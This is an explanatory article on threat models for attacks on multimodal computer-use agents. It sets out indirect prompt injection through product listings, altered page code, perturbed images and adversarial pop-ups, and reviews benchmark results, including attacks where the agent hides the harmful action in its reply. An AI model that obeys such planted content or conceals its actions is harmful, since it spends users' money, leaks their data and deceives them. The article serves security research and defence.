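# Threat models and attacker assumptions in adversarial manipulation of multimodal AI agents

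## What a multimodal agent sees and who can change it

A multimodal agent is an AI model that takes in images as well as text and acts in software, usually by clicking, typing or calling tools. The most familiar kind is the computer-use agent, which operates a browser or desktop through its screen to do tasks for a user, such as booking a room, filling in a form or ordering household goods. To do these tasks, the agent has to read pages, files, messages and notifications, nearly all of which were written by someone other than the user. This material makes up the agent's environment, which is everything it observes and acts on apart from the user's request and its own instructions.

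Anyone who can change an agent's environment may be able to change what the agent does. Adversarial manipulation is a deliberate change to the environment that aims to make the agent do what the attacker wants. The severity of the threat depends on details such as whether the attacker can write one product description or controls the whole website, and whether they have a copy of the model to test attacks on. Security researchers record these details in a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they want, what they can change and what they know. Any threat model for an agent has to start with how the agent perceives its environment.

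### The agent loop

An agent works in a repeating cycle. Take a user who wants a kettle:

1. The user types a goal, *g*: buy an electric kettle for less than £40.
2. The software around the model captures an observation, *s*, such as a screenshot of a shop's home page, and sends it to the model together with *g*.
3. The model returns an action, *a*, such as a click on the search box.
4. The software carries out the action, the shop's page changes, and the software captures the changed page as the next observation.

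Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model replies in words instead of asking for another action. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Caution for the Environment*, write the cycle as

$$a_t \leftarrow A(s_t, g), \qquad s_{t+1} \leftarrow (s_t, a_t),$$

where *A* is the agent and *t* counts the steps. The goal stays fixed while the observations keep changing, and after the first message the user need not contribute anything.

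The model does not operate the browser directly. It sends requests to software that carries them out, which Zhu and Cai (2026) call the harness in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*. They analyze the model, harness, environment and user separately because a different set of commands or form of feedback can change the results even when the model stays the same. The harness also determines how often the model sees the screen. Claude models can request several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a new screenshot, according to *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's documentation for connecting them to a desktop. Such a batch can complete a consequential action within a single turn, so Anthropic advises developers who want human confirmation to ask for it before each action in the batch.

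An agent may receive a screenshot, the page's text without its layout, or the accessibility tree, a text description of the kind screen readers use, which lists links, buttons and text boxes by name. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* offers the model all three. The model usually uses the tree to find something to click, and screenshots for images and anything the tree does not describe. Each form exposes the agent to different attacks. A slight change to the pixels of a product photograph can only affect an agent that receives the picture. Words outside the visible part of a page may reach an agent that reads the full tree but not one that works from screenshots.

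Papers define the state differently. Ma and colleagues use *s* for the screen as the agent perceives it. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions under incomplete information, in which the full state has a hidden component *h* and an observation *o*. Ma and colleagues' *s* corresponds to *o*. The hidden component includes what a button will really do, where a form sends its contents, and who wrote a given paragraph. The agent in this model also chooses based on its whole history of observations and actions, not just the latest screen, so a sentence it read on the third page can still influence what it does on the tenth.

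An agent's actions have consequences outside the model. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes these actions as passing through an interface that carries authority, and distinguishes the action a model selects from the permission the system finally exercises. An agent in a browser where the user has logged in can spend the user's money and send messages in the user's name. A stranger who wrote a page the agent reads can't do these things directly, and so has a reason to manipulate the agent.

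### How a stranger's words come to work as instructions

An ordinary program keeps the programmer's commands separate from the data they operate on, but a language model receives instructions and data as one sequence. The sequence begins with the user's request, followed by the first page, a record of the first action, and the next page. The model produces its next action from all of it.

Developers label the content that tools return to an agent. Under Anthropic's scheme, the harness returns page content in a message with the role "user", the same role as the original request, and an inner wrapper identifies the content as tool output. OpenAI has developers return a screenshot as a separate type of item, tied to the request that prompted it. These labels show that content came from the browser, but not who wrote each part of it. A screenshot of a marketplace, for example, is a single image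 containing the platform's menu, an advertiser's banner and a seller's photograph. Ma and colleagues point out that a chat window displays incoming messages exactly as sent, so outsiders routinely control part of the screen.

A label also works only to the extent that the model follows it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from the text so far, and that this operation does not treat instructions and data differently. Training a model to favour its user's instructions, or marking the data as data, adds a distinction that is not built into the underlying technology.

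Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes a related weakness in older telephone networks, which carried voices and control signals on the same line, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. A new signalling system, standard by the 1980s, fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel. The essay groups attacks on language models with this one and with SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a field meant for data. David C agrees that the attacks resemble SQL injection but thinks the comparison is a dangerous guide to fixing them. Programmers can fix SQL injection completely with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats user input as a command. He knows of no equivalent for language models and suspects there may never be one. He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged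 component that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. His prediction is a judgement and could be wrong, but the description of how current models take in text is much harder to dispute.

Attacks that exploit this have been called prompt injection since 2022. At first the discussion mostly concerned users who typed hostile text into a chatbot themselves. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first full account of the more troubling case, in which the user is innocent. In this attack, which they called indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that a model is likely to retrieve. When someone else's request leads the model to that material, the attacker influences a system they have never had access to. The paper compared this to running untrusted code. Once a model can call other programs, processing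 a retrieved document in effect lets whoever wrote it submit a program written in English.

Greshake and colleagues also classified the ways an attacker could deliver the text. An attacker might put it on a public page and push the page up the search rankings, email it to someone whose assistant reads the inbox, or trick users into copying it into the chat. They noted that the text could be invisible to the person viewing the page, and that an image could also carry the instructions if the model can read images. The possible harms they listed included stolen data, fraud, false summaries, and messages that spread themselves from one email assistant to the next.

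They mostly considered search chatbots, mail assistants and code-completion tools, which did little on their own. Their argument also applies to agents that click and type, where the stakes are higher. They also made a comparison that still shapes the subject. Earlier attacks on machine-learning models tended to need optimisation methods and some knowledge of the model, whereas indirect prompt injection may need only the ability to write a persuasive paragraph where the model will read it.

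### Three encounters on the way to a kettle

Suppose the agent from the example has opened a large online marketplace where many independent sellers list their goods.

A box appears over the page, offering a coupon to anyone who joins the mailing list. The marketplace controls this box, and its marketing staff wrote it to attract human shoppers. It has nothing to do with the kettle, so the agent should close it and continue. If the agent signs the user up instead, the user is on a mailing list they did not ask for, but no attack has taken place. Such content is called a benign distraction because it is irrelevant to the user's goal and can distract the agent, but is not designed to mislead it. It differs from an attack in its intent and design, neither of which the agent can observe.

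Once the box is gone, the agent opens a listing for a kettle. After the capacity and wattage, the description continues with a passage written to make shopping agents choose this product whatever their users asked for. The attacker here is the seller. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) builds its threat model around such a person, a legitimate user of the platform who can edit only the text and picture of their own product. The seller cannot change rival listings, the design of the site, the buyer's request or the model. This attacker access, meaning the part of the environment an attacker can alter, is narrow but useful, because an agent can hardly choose a kettle without looking at product descriptions, whereas it can ignore a coupon and still do its job. The seller could also leave the text alone and alter the product photograph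 by amounts too small for a person to notice. Wu and colleagues consider this more worrying because it is harder to detect and easier to deny.

In the last encounter, at the checkout, somebody has altered the page's code. This could be an employee of the marketplace, a supplier whose script the page loads, or an intruder on the server. If a search result had led the agent to a fraudulent shop, the fraudster would have had this control from the start. Any of these attackers can change far more than the seller can. The code determines both what appears on the screen and what goes into the accessibility tree, so the attacker can make the two disagree or supply text that only the agent will read. They can also change what a button does without changing how it looks. This alters the hidden part of the state, so the agent has nothing to notice. The attacker still doesn't control the user's goal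 *g* or the standing instructions from the agent's developer.

### Trust, knowledge and measurement

Wu and colleagues divide the environment into a trusted part, which the attacker cannot modify, and an untrusted part, which the attacker can. The division depends on who the attacker is. The checkout page, for example, is trusted when the attacker is a seller, but not when someone has altered the page's code. Developers use the word "untrusted" differently. Anthropic calls everything a page supplies untrusted input, and OpenAI's *Computer use* applies the word to screenshots, page text, PDFs, emails and chats, adding that only the user's direct instructions count as permission. Even an honest shop is untrusted by this definition, which depends on who may instruct the agent rather than who is likely to cheat.

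The developers' rule is sensible but covers only part of the problem, because the agent must still rely on the page for facts. In some of the tests by Wu and colleagues, the attacker's goal is to mislead the agent about an item's price, colour or material. A seller can do this without issuing any order that the agent could refuse.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has its parameters, the numbers that training produced, and can calculate which small change to an input will push the output in a chosen direction. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters and must either work by trial and error or use a transfer attack, which means developing the attack on a model they do have and hoping it carries over. An attacker may have white-box access to only part of an agent. As Wu and colleagues describe, some agents first pass images through a separate captioning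 model, and an attacker may know the captioner's parameters but not the main model's.

The experiments repeatedly use two measures. The attack success rate is the share of attack trials in which the attacker achieves their goal. Utility is how often the agent completes the user's legitimate task, with or without an attack or a defence in place.

An attack's measured success rate depends on what counts as a trial. Wu and colleagues, for example, keep only tasks that a capable agent could complete without interference, and start each trial on the page that contains the manipulated item so that the agent encounters the attack. This is reasonable, but the resulting rate applies only to agents that have already reached the seller's listing, and does not estimate how many shopping agents the seller would manipulate overall. Wu and colleagues also require the attacker's goal to have success criteria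 distinct from the user's. Otherwise, an agent that buys the seller's £35 kettle could satisfy both the seller and, on a literal reading, the user.

Some studies also report an attempt rate, the share of trials in which the agent starts to pursue the attacker's goal, whether or not it finishes. If an agent puts the wrong kettle in the basket and then gets stuck on the payment form, the trial counts as an attempt but not as a success. An agent that often fails this way would have a low attack success rate more because it can't fill in the form than because it resists the attack, and a later model that is better at payment forms could complete the purchase.

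## How a threat model is specified

The kettle seller runs a shop on the marketplace and wants shopping agents to buy their kettle. They can edit one description and one photograph, they don't know who is shopping or which model the agent runs on, and they would lose their account if the platform noticed the manipulation. Each of these facts fills in one field of a threat model. If a paper leaves a field blank, its readers can't tell which real attackers the results apply to.

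### The fields

The attacker's identity matters mostly because of what it implies about the other fields, especially access. It also separates attacks from ordinary malfunctions. *SoK* (Sun, Chang et al., 2024), a survey of threats to multimodal models, starts from the usual engineering distinction, in which safety concerns unintended failures and security concerns deliberate ones. By that distinction, the marketplace's coupon box is a safety problem and the seller's planted passage is a security problem.

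An attacker's goals usually fall into three categories from computer security. An attack on confidentiality extracts private data, an attack on integrity changes what the agent does, and an attack on availability stops the agent from working. For someone using an agent to buy a kettle, these attacks could mean a leaked home address, the wrong kettle, or an agent that never reaches the checkout. An experiment needs a narrower goal that researchers can check, such as making the agent issue a specific command with specific arguments.

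Access is easiest to compare when it has units. Wu and colleagues let the seller alter one image, with the limit

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le 16/256,$$

where δ is the change to the image and the norm picks out the largest change to any pixel value. No value may move by more than 16 steps on a 256-step scale, a conventional stand-in for what a person would overlook. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, allow about 32 steps, measured from a starting image, inside a fixed region of 700 by 500 pixels.

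An attacker's knowledge has at least four parts: what they know about the model, any defence around it, the user and the task. An attacker may know a lot about one of these and nothing about another, as when someone has downloaded the model but knows nothing about the user. Many attackers fall between white-box and black-box. These grey-box attackers know only part of the system, such as its design or one of its components.

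The budget of attempts is the number of tries an attacker gets. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If an attack succeeds in 0.5% of tries, an attacker with 100 independent tries has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Real tries are seldom independent, because a model that resists a text once will often resist it again, and an attacker who sees the agent's replies can improve the text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a public competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, in which entrants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. The 8,648 successful attacks were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

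Whether an attack counts as stealthy depends on who might notice it. Wu and colleagues want a person looking at the page not to notice that the photograph was altered. *EIA* (Environmental Injection Attack; Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2024) requires that the agent still complete the user's task, because a failed booking would make the user suspicious. In the Arena, the agent's final reply must usually give no sign of the attack. An attack can meet one of these requirements and fail another. For example, a bystander would notice a garish banner at once, but the agent's reply may give no sign of it.

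Finally, a threat model lists what the attacker may not do. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) allows the attacker to write the documents and tool outputs that the agent reads, but not to edit the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the defence or the code that scores the test. Liu and colleagues also rule out changes to the model's parameters and to the software that turns its replies into actions. Some of these exclusions describe what real attackers can't reach. Editing the scoring code is banned because it would make the experiment's results meaningless.

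### What changes when one field changes

An experiment from before the current generation of agents shows how much a single field can matter. Evtimov, Howes and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions*, attacked models that label memes as hateful or not hateful from their image and text together. The attacker altered the image, aiming to flip the label while leaving the meaning intact for a human reader. The models were right only 60–70% of the time even without interference, so the researchers counted only memes that a model had labelled correctly beforehand:

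$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{\text{memes labelled correctly before and wrongly after}}{\text{memes labelled correctly before}}.$$

They then varied what the attacker knew. With the complete model, the attacker flipped 98% of these memes. An attacker who had only the training data, and used it to build a substitute model, flipped 44%. Some classifiers relied on a publicly available object detector, and an attacker with access to only that component flipped 45% of the memes those classifiers had got right. A skilled attacker with none of this, working from general-purpose public image classifiers, flipped 12–17%, and random noise flipped 5–8%.

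The models would look defenceless if a paper reported only the first figure, and fairly robust if it reported only the last. The object detector result is the most useful for understanding agents, since developers often build agents from public components. The percentages don't carry over to agents, because these models produced a single label and took no actions.

The test for success can change a result just as much. Liu and colleagues, who try to make an agent run terminal commands, report a success rate about four times as high under their loosest test as under their strictest. The rate is 84.5% if the model's output only has to contain the attacker's command, 47.0% if the agent's software has to accept the command as an action, and 20.3% if the computer has to end up in the state the attacker wanted.

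There is also the question of what the agent would have done anyway. Alpay and Alpay pair each attack with a harmless version of the same task and subtract one rate from the other:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Adv}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}V(x_i^{1})-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}V(x_i^{0}).$$

Here $x_i^1$ is the version with the attack, $x_i^0$ is the harmless version, and *V* is 1 if the agent does the forbidden thing and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose agents choose the seller's kettle in 30% of trials with the planted passage and in 20% with an ordinary description. The passage then accounts for 10 percentage points, and the other 20 are choices expected without it. Few attack studies make this subtraction explicit, though it matters most for agents that are easily distracted. Alpay and Alpay ran their own test on only two small models. The test detects only exact strings, so, as they acknowledge, it misses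 secrets that the model leaks in paraphrase.

### Schemes for sorting attackers

Several authors have tried to standardise the fields. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, published in April, reviews 116 papers and describes an attacker in four fields:

- Position is the attacker's relation to the agent system. An external attacker can only place content where the agent may find it, a semi-trusted one is a legitimate user with bounded access, and a supply-chain attacker can compromise the models, tools or frameworks from which the system is built.
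- Knowledge is black-box, grey-box or white-box.
- Goal is confidentiality, integrity or availability.
- Persistence separates a single interaction from a campaign over many sessions.

The scheme would classify the kettle seller as external, black-box, targeting integrity, and one-shot. It could classify an intruder who has rewritten the marketplace's checkout page the same way, because position describes the attacker's relation to the agent, not how much of the page they control. The scheme also has no field for what the attacker knows about the user. It works well for sorting a large literature but is too coarse to specify an experiment.

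Chu's most useful addition is persistence. In Chu's example, an agent reads a document during a routine search. The document corrupts the agent's long-term memory, and the damage appears weeks later in an unrelated session. Neither session alone contains evidence of both the cause and the effect. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that cross sessions. One person classified all the papers, so the survey's exact counts are uncertain, but a few misclassified papers are less likely to change the finding that no benchmark tests these attacks.

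Chu also ranks the parties to an agent by whose instructions should take priority: the developer, then the operator who deploys it, then the user, and last the environment. Indirect prompt injection works when the agent gives instructions from the environment a higher priority than this ranking allows. The ranking doesn't measure how dangerous each party is. A dishonest operator and a poisoned software package require different controls, and Chu warns against any defence that assumes every party is honest.

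*Systematic Categorization, Construction and Evaluation of New Attacks*, which Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) first released in July 2024, has a different purpose. At that time there was little work on attacks against agents that operate phones, and the paper sets out a procedure for finding attacks that nobody had yet tried:

1. List the places the attacker's content could come from and the forms it could take.
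2. List what is worth attacking in each part of the agent, namely its perception, reasoning, memory and cooperation with other models.
3. List the possible consequences, again as confidentiality, integrity and availability.
4. Trace the paths by which content could travel through those parts and change the final action.
5. Judge which of the resulting combinations an attacker could carry out.

The procedure has three sources of attack content. App data could be the icon of a malicious app that the user has installed, system data could be a wallpaper from a wallpaper market, and web data is part of a page. Whatever the source, the content ends up in the screenshot. If *x* is the original screenshot, *m* marks the small region the attacker controls and δ is what they put there, the agent receives

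$$x^{*}=x\cdot(1-m)+m\cdot\delta.$$

The content can be a meaningful picture, an image change that people can't perceive, readable text, or strings that mean nothing to a human. Combining these four forms with three sources, three consequences and four parts of the agent gives 144 combinations, of which Yang and colleagues judged 34 feasible. An analyst who goes through the combinations has to consider cases that are easy to miss, such as the wallpaper, which needs no web page.

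Judgements about which attacks are feasible go out of date. Yang and colleagues classed imperceptible image changes as hard to implement, and left open whether such changes could disrupt a large model's reasoning about complex actions. By 2026, Liu and colleagues could trigger terminal commands with a trained image patch, though they had access to the target models' parameters when training it.

The adversarial machine-learning taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the general reference for this vocabulary. The 2025 edition sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It lists indirect prompt injection as an attack on generative models.

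### Six published specifications

The table compares the attackers in six studies. The only one not yet introduced is *RedTeamCUA*, in which Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) plant text on a website to cause damage on the user's own computer. The table lists this study and *EIA* by title because Zeyi Liao is the first author of both.

| Study | Access | Knowledge of the user | Knowledge of the model | Success test |
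|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Page contents, altered on their way to the agent; the test uses a pop-up box | Reads the user's messages and so knows the goal | Not specified; the attack uses no parameters | The agent's next action follows the box |
| Wu and colleagues | One piece of text or one image in the attacker's own listing or post | Not specified; the testers pick an item on the task's route | Text: no parameters. Image: a captioner's parameters, or transfer from public image models | A script checks the final state of the site and, where relevant, the agent's answer |
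| Liao and colleagues, *EIA* | The page's code, through a contaminated library or a dishonest developer | Knows neither the request nor the agent's earlier actions | Not specified; the attack uses no parameters | The agent leaks the targeted personal data, or the whole request, at one step |
| Liao and colleagues, *RedTeamCUA* | Text in places where ordinary users may post, send messages or share files | Does not know the request, but anticipates it from the page's subject | No access to the parameters or the agent's prompts | A program checks whether the harmful task was carried out |
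| Liu and colleagues, *AgentHijack* | One visible image region at a fixed place on a page | Not specified; the patch is trained on several different prompts | Trains the patch on the target model itself | A script checks the final state of the computer |
| Dziemian and colleagues, the Arena | One marked slot in an email, file, web page or other source | Sees the whole conversation so far | Model names hidden; the agent's responses visible | In most scenarios, the agent takes the harmful action and its final reply conceals this |

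No attacker here is the strongest in every column. The one in Ma and colleagues' test knows what the user wants, the one in *AgentHijack* can train on the model, and the one in *EIA* controls the page but knows neither the user's request nor the parameters. Comparing their success rates therefore can't show which attack is the most dangerous. The tests also define success differently. Ma and colleagues score a single click, while an attack in *AgentHijack* succeeds only if it ends in a changed file or a stopped service.

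An experiment can also rely on knowledge that its attacker is assumed to lack. The attacker in *RedTeamCUA* doesn't know the user's request, but the testers do, and they study cases where the request matches what the attacker anticipated. They acknowledge that these are high-risk conditions. The design is a sensible way to test whether an agent is vulnerable once the attacker has guessed correctly, but it doesn't measure how often a stranger would guess correctly.

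### How strong an attacker to assume

Security researchers often assume that the attacker knows more than most real attackers do. One reason is Kerckhoffs's principle, which cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century and which holds that a system should remain secure even when the enemy knows how it works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues, applies this principle to machine learning. It covers adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err, and recommends testing a defence against an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works. The meme experiment supports the principle, since its attacker needed only a component that anyone could download. Details of a system also tend to leak as employees leave and attackers probe it.

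The other reason is logical. Let *W* be the set of attacks open to a weak attacker and *S* the set open to a strong one. If the strong attacker can do everything the weak one can, then

$$\max_{a\in W}P(\text{success}\mid a)\;\le\;\max_{a\in S}P(\text{success}\mid a).$$

A defence that holds against every attack in *S* also holds against every attack in *W*, so one hard test can replace many easier ones.

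The inequality is sound but easy to misapply. It requires *S* to contain *W*, and attackers who look strong often don't meet that condition. Someone who has the model's parameters but may change only pixels can't write a forum comment, so a defence that resists the pixel attack may still fail against the comment. The inequality also concerns the best attack available, whereas an experiment measures only the attacks the researchers thought of. Researchers who give their attacker full knowledge but use that knowledge poorly have not tested the worst case.

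*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) argues for constraining the attacker so that results predict harm. Much of the field at that time studied attackers who could make only tiny changes to an image, but Gilmer and colleagues could find few real situations in which an attacker would be so restricted. For example, someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao et al.) objects that some agent studies give the attacker too much control, letting them change a whole page when platforms prevent outsiders from changing anything beyond their own posts.

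Prediction takes more than a success rate in any case. For a single task, roughly,

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{planted})\times P(\text{seen}\mid\text{planted})\times P(\text{success}\mid\text{seen}).$$

Most experiments in the table, including Wu and colleagues', start at the attack, so they estimate only the last term. A very powerful attacker can push that term close to 1 while the first term is close to 0. Developers who respond to the last term alone may give up much utility to stop an attack that rarely happens.

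Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, because entrants in the Arena saw the conversation and knew the exact action to aim for, which real attackers would have to find out for themselves. The bound holds only if real attackers are no more skilled or patient than the entrants. A criminal group with months to work might find attacks that a three-week competition missed.

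The two positions are largely compatible because they suit different claims. To show that an agent is vulnerable, researchers should assume the attacker has as little knowledge and access as possible, since anyone with an account can carry out an attack that needs only one forum comment. Tests of a defence should instead assume as much knowledge and access as possible, including knowledge of the defence. Results are weak when an attack requires the model's parameters and control of the whole page, or when a defence has been tested only against attackers who didn't know about it.

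## Experiments on benign distraction and its deliberate use

An agent receives both the marketplace's coupon box and the seller's planted passage as content on a page. Researchers can compare the two by measuring how often content not aimed at the agent misleads it, and then letting an attacker rewrite that content. Ma and colleagues did this in a paper first released in August 2024. The models they tested are long out of date, but the experiment is worth describing in detail because it shows how easily distraction and attack are conflated.

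### Distraction without an attacker

Ma and colleagues split what the agent observes into useful and distracting content:

$$s_t=(\{c_t^{\text{use}}\},\{c_t^{\text{dist}}\}).$$

They then label the actions that the screen allows. A gold action serves the user's goal, and a distracted action follows the distracting content. An answer that matches no action available on the screen is invalid. When the coupon box covers the shop's page, closing it is gold, signing up for the mailing list is distracted, and clicking a search box hidden behind it is invalid.

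The dataset has 1,198 screenshots, each with a goal and a set of labelled actions. GPT-4 wrote most of the distractions, which fall into four scenarios:

- **Pop-up (662 samples):** a box covers a web shop's home page, and the agent should decline or close it.
- **Search (250):** one invented result sits among real search results.
- **Recommendation (176):** an invented product replaces one of the real products listed for a shopping query.
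- **Chat (110):** messages in a chat room give directions for a task other than the user's.

Ma and colleagues call all four distractions benign, but the label fits some better than others. Coupon boxes are common on ordinary websites, but someone has to create a fake search result, and a chat message with directions for a different task is close to an indirect prompt injection.

The researchers tested ten models with three kinds of prompt. In the direct prompt, they gave the model the goal and the screenshot and asked for the next action. In the chain-of-thought prompt, they asked it to list everything clickable before choosing. In the third, they supplied the list of available actions, without the labels, so the model hardly had to read the screen.

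With the direct prompt, GPT-4o had the highest share of gold actions, 74.31%, and 9.09% of its actions were distracted. The 9.09% figure weights the four scenarios equally, although more than half the samples are pop-ups. Weighting by sample would lower it to about 7%. GLM-4v was the most easily distracted model, at 28.36%. SeeClick, a model trained specifically to operate interfaces, was the least distracted, at 6.84%, but 47.46% of its actions were invalid. When shown a pop-up, it often clicked the extreme top right corner of the screen, apparently in a failed attempt to close the box. Its low distraction rate may therefore be partly due to inaccurate clicking.

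GPT-4o's distracted actions varied a good deal with the scenario and the prompt:

| Scenario | Direct prompt | Chain of thought | Actions listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | 6.53% | 16.08% | 26.01% |
| Search | 2.40% | 4.40% | 15.20% |
| Recommendation | 7.95% | 6.25% | 5.68% |
| Chat | 19.09% | 13.64% | 30.00% |

Surprisingly, in the pop-up row, listing the available actions nearly eliminated invalid answers, which fell from 6.83% to 0.94%, yet distracted actions quadrupled. Former invalid answers can account for only about 6 of the 19 extra percentage points. The rest replaced gold actions, so GPT-4o chose worse when it was given the list. Ma and colleagues conclude that better perception alone won't keep agents on task, and they advise caution about turning screens into text. GPT-4o may have chosen worse because a plain list of buttons omits the layout, including which buttons belong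 to the pop-up.

Chain of thought caused a different problem. GPT-4o's rate of gold actions on pop-ups fell from 86.64% to 38.33%, largely because the model identified useful icons behind the pop-up and tried to click them without closing it first.

### Interruptions in working software

Each of those trials consists of one screenshot and one action, so it can't show whether an agent would have recovered from a mistake. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *D-GARA*, let agents carry on. They ran 152 tasks in real Android apps and interrupted them with low-battery warnings, permission requests, lost connections and crashes. An agent's choice had consequences: refusing a map app permission to use the phone's location, for example, could close the app. Their robustness measure counts only tasks that an agent could do undisturbed:

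$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\text{tasks completed both with and without the interruption}}{\text{tasks completed without it}}.$$

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 73.77% and GPT-4o 66.67%. AgentCPM-GUI, a small model trained for phone interfaces, managed only 39.56%.

A further test by Chen and colleagues suggests that some of this robustness is shallow. Many interruptions can be dismissed, for example with a button that closes an update notice, and agents usually do this. When the researchers left only the button that starts the update, so that the agent had to go through with it and then return to its task, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell from 96.15% to 41.27% and AgentCPM-GUI's from 82.35% to 9.30%. These agents had mostly learned to close interruptions, which works well against ordinary ones, but an attacker who designs a pop-up can decide what its buttons do.

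Newer models still have trouble with interference. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested seven agent frameworks, six running on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.8. The test covered 207 web and mobile tasks and 42 kinds of interference, including slow loading, incoming calls and badly labelled controls. Every framework completed fewer tasks under interference, with relative losses between 13.8% and 78.6%. Delays and interruptions did more harm than changes to the page's appearance.

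Agents' success without interference poorly predicted their success with it. Two phone agents, both running on GPT-5.5, each completed 40.0% of tasks in clean conditions, but under interference one fell to 25.7% and the other to 8.6%. With only 35 phone tasks, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is large and must come from the software around the model.

The interference also made agents less safe. The researchers marked certain actions in each task as unsafe. The share of runs in which Anthropic's agent avoided these actions fell from 98.6% to 78.6%. No attacker was involved, but "non-adversarial" is a loose description here too, because the 42 kinds of interference include fake search bars and deceptive video thumbnails.

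### When an attacker writes the pop-up

Ma and colleagues next put their attacker, who reads the user's message and alters the page in transit, in charge of the pop-up:

$$s_{\text{adv}}\leftarrow \mathrm{Adv}(g,s),\qquad a_{\text{dist}}=A(g,s_{\text{adv}}).$$

This position is hard to reach because encrypted connections are designed to prevent it. From there, the attacker has a language model write a distraction that suits the user's goal. The attacker can then relabel the accept button so that it seems to serve both the offer and the user's goal, relabel the reject button in emotional language, or do both. The rest of the box still makes clear what the buttons do, but the agents often ignored it.

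| Pop-up | GPT-4o gold | GPT-4o distracted | GLM-4v gold | GLM-4v distracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 93.64% | 5.00% | 7.27% | 60.45% |
| "Accept" button rewritten | 57.89% | 39.47% | 18.42% | 57.89% |
| "Reject" button rewritten | 54.17% | 33.33% | 0.00% | 70.83% |
| Both rewritten | 55.56% | 40.00% | 6.67% | 66.67% |

GPT-4o went from following one pop-up in twenty to two in five. A change this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the attack covered only eight goals, but its cause is much less certain.

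The main difficulty is that the attacker's pop-ups differ from the baseline in two ways, because they are written for the user's goal and also have rewritten buttons. Separating the two effects would also require testing pop-ups written for the goal with ordinary buttons, and pop-ups with manipulative buttons written without knowledge of the goal. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026), a benchmark of misleading charts, has the kind of control that is missing here. The pages in each pair share the same task, available actions and scoring, and differ only in the chart.

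GPT-4 may also have been given the user's goal when it wrote the baseline distractions. According to the paper's description of its method, GPT-4 wrote them from the page alone, but the example prompt in the appendix includes the user's goal and an instruction to write temptations closely related to it. If the researchers used that prompt throughout, GPT-4 had the goal for both versions, and the rewritten buttons probably account for most of the increase.

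The goals may also differ. The baseline percentages for both models are consistent with a total of 220 pop-ups, the size of one of the three groups in the main dataset, apparently the one with two buttons. The percentages for the combined attack are consistent with a total of 45. If these totals are right, the baseline includes many goals on which nobody tried the attack.

The results for GLM-4v are even weaker. With the "reject" button rewritten, its gold, distracted and invalid shares add up to 141.66%, because the paper gives 70.83% for both distracted and invalid actions. The invalid share should probably be 29.17%. With the "accept" button rewritten, GLM-4v was distracted slightly less often than at baseline, although Ma and colleagues write that rewriting raised the rate for both models. GLM-4v already follows 60% of ordinary pop-ups, so an attacker has little to gain by rewriting the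 buttons.

So the experiment supports the claim that simple changes to a pop-up can make a fairly steady model much less reliable. It doesn't show how much the attacker gained from reading the user's message.

### Average case and worst case

The difference between distraction and attack is easier to define than it was to test. Let *p(c, g)* be the chance that an agent follows content *c* when its user's goal is *g*. Benign content comes from some distribution *D*, the mixture of coupons, warnings and notices that appears on pages regardless of *g*. *ENVS* (2026), for example, simulates a harmless second user who takes notes or browses folders in other programs while the agent works. A test of benign distraction estimates the average of *p(c, g)* over *D*.

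An attacker chooses *c* from the set *C* of things they are able to place on the page, and looks for one that works. An attacker who doesn't know the goal has to choose one text for all users, while one who knows it can choose a different text for each. If *C* includes everything in *D*, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{g}\,\mathbb{E}_{c\sim D}[p(c,g)]\;\le\;\max_{c\in C}\mathbb{E}_{g}[p(c,g)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{g}\Big[\max_{c\in C}p(c,g)\Big].$$

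The first step holds because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. The second holds because choosing a text for each goal works at least as well as choosing one text for all of them. Suppose half of the agents visiting a shop are buying kettles and half are buying books, and one message always diverts the first group while another always diverts the second. An attacker who can see the goal succeeds every time, compared with half the time for an attacker who must pick one message.

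Some experiments assume a level of knowledge in between. *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (2026) generates pop-ups from the name of the app open on the phone. Someone who knows which app is open can guess a good deal about what the user wants without reading their messages.

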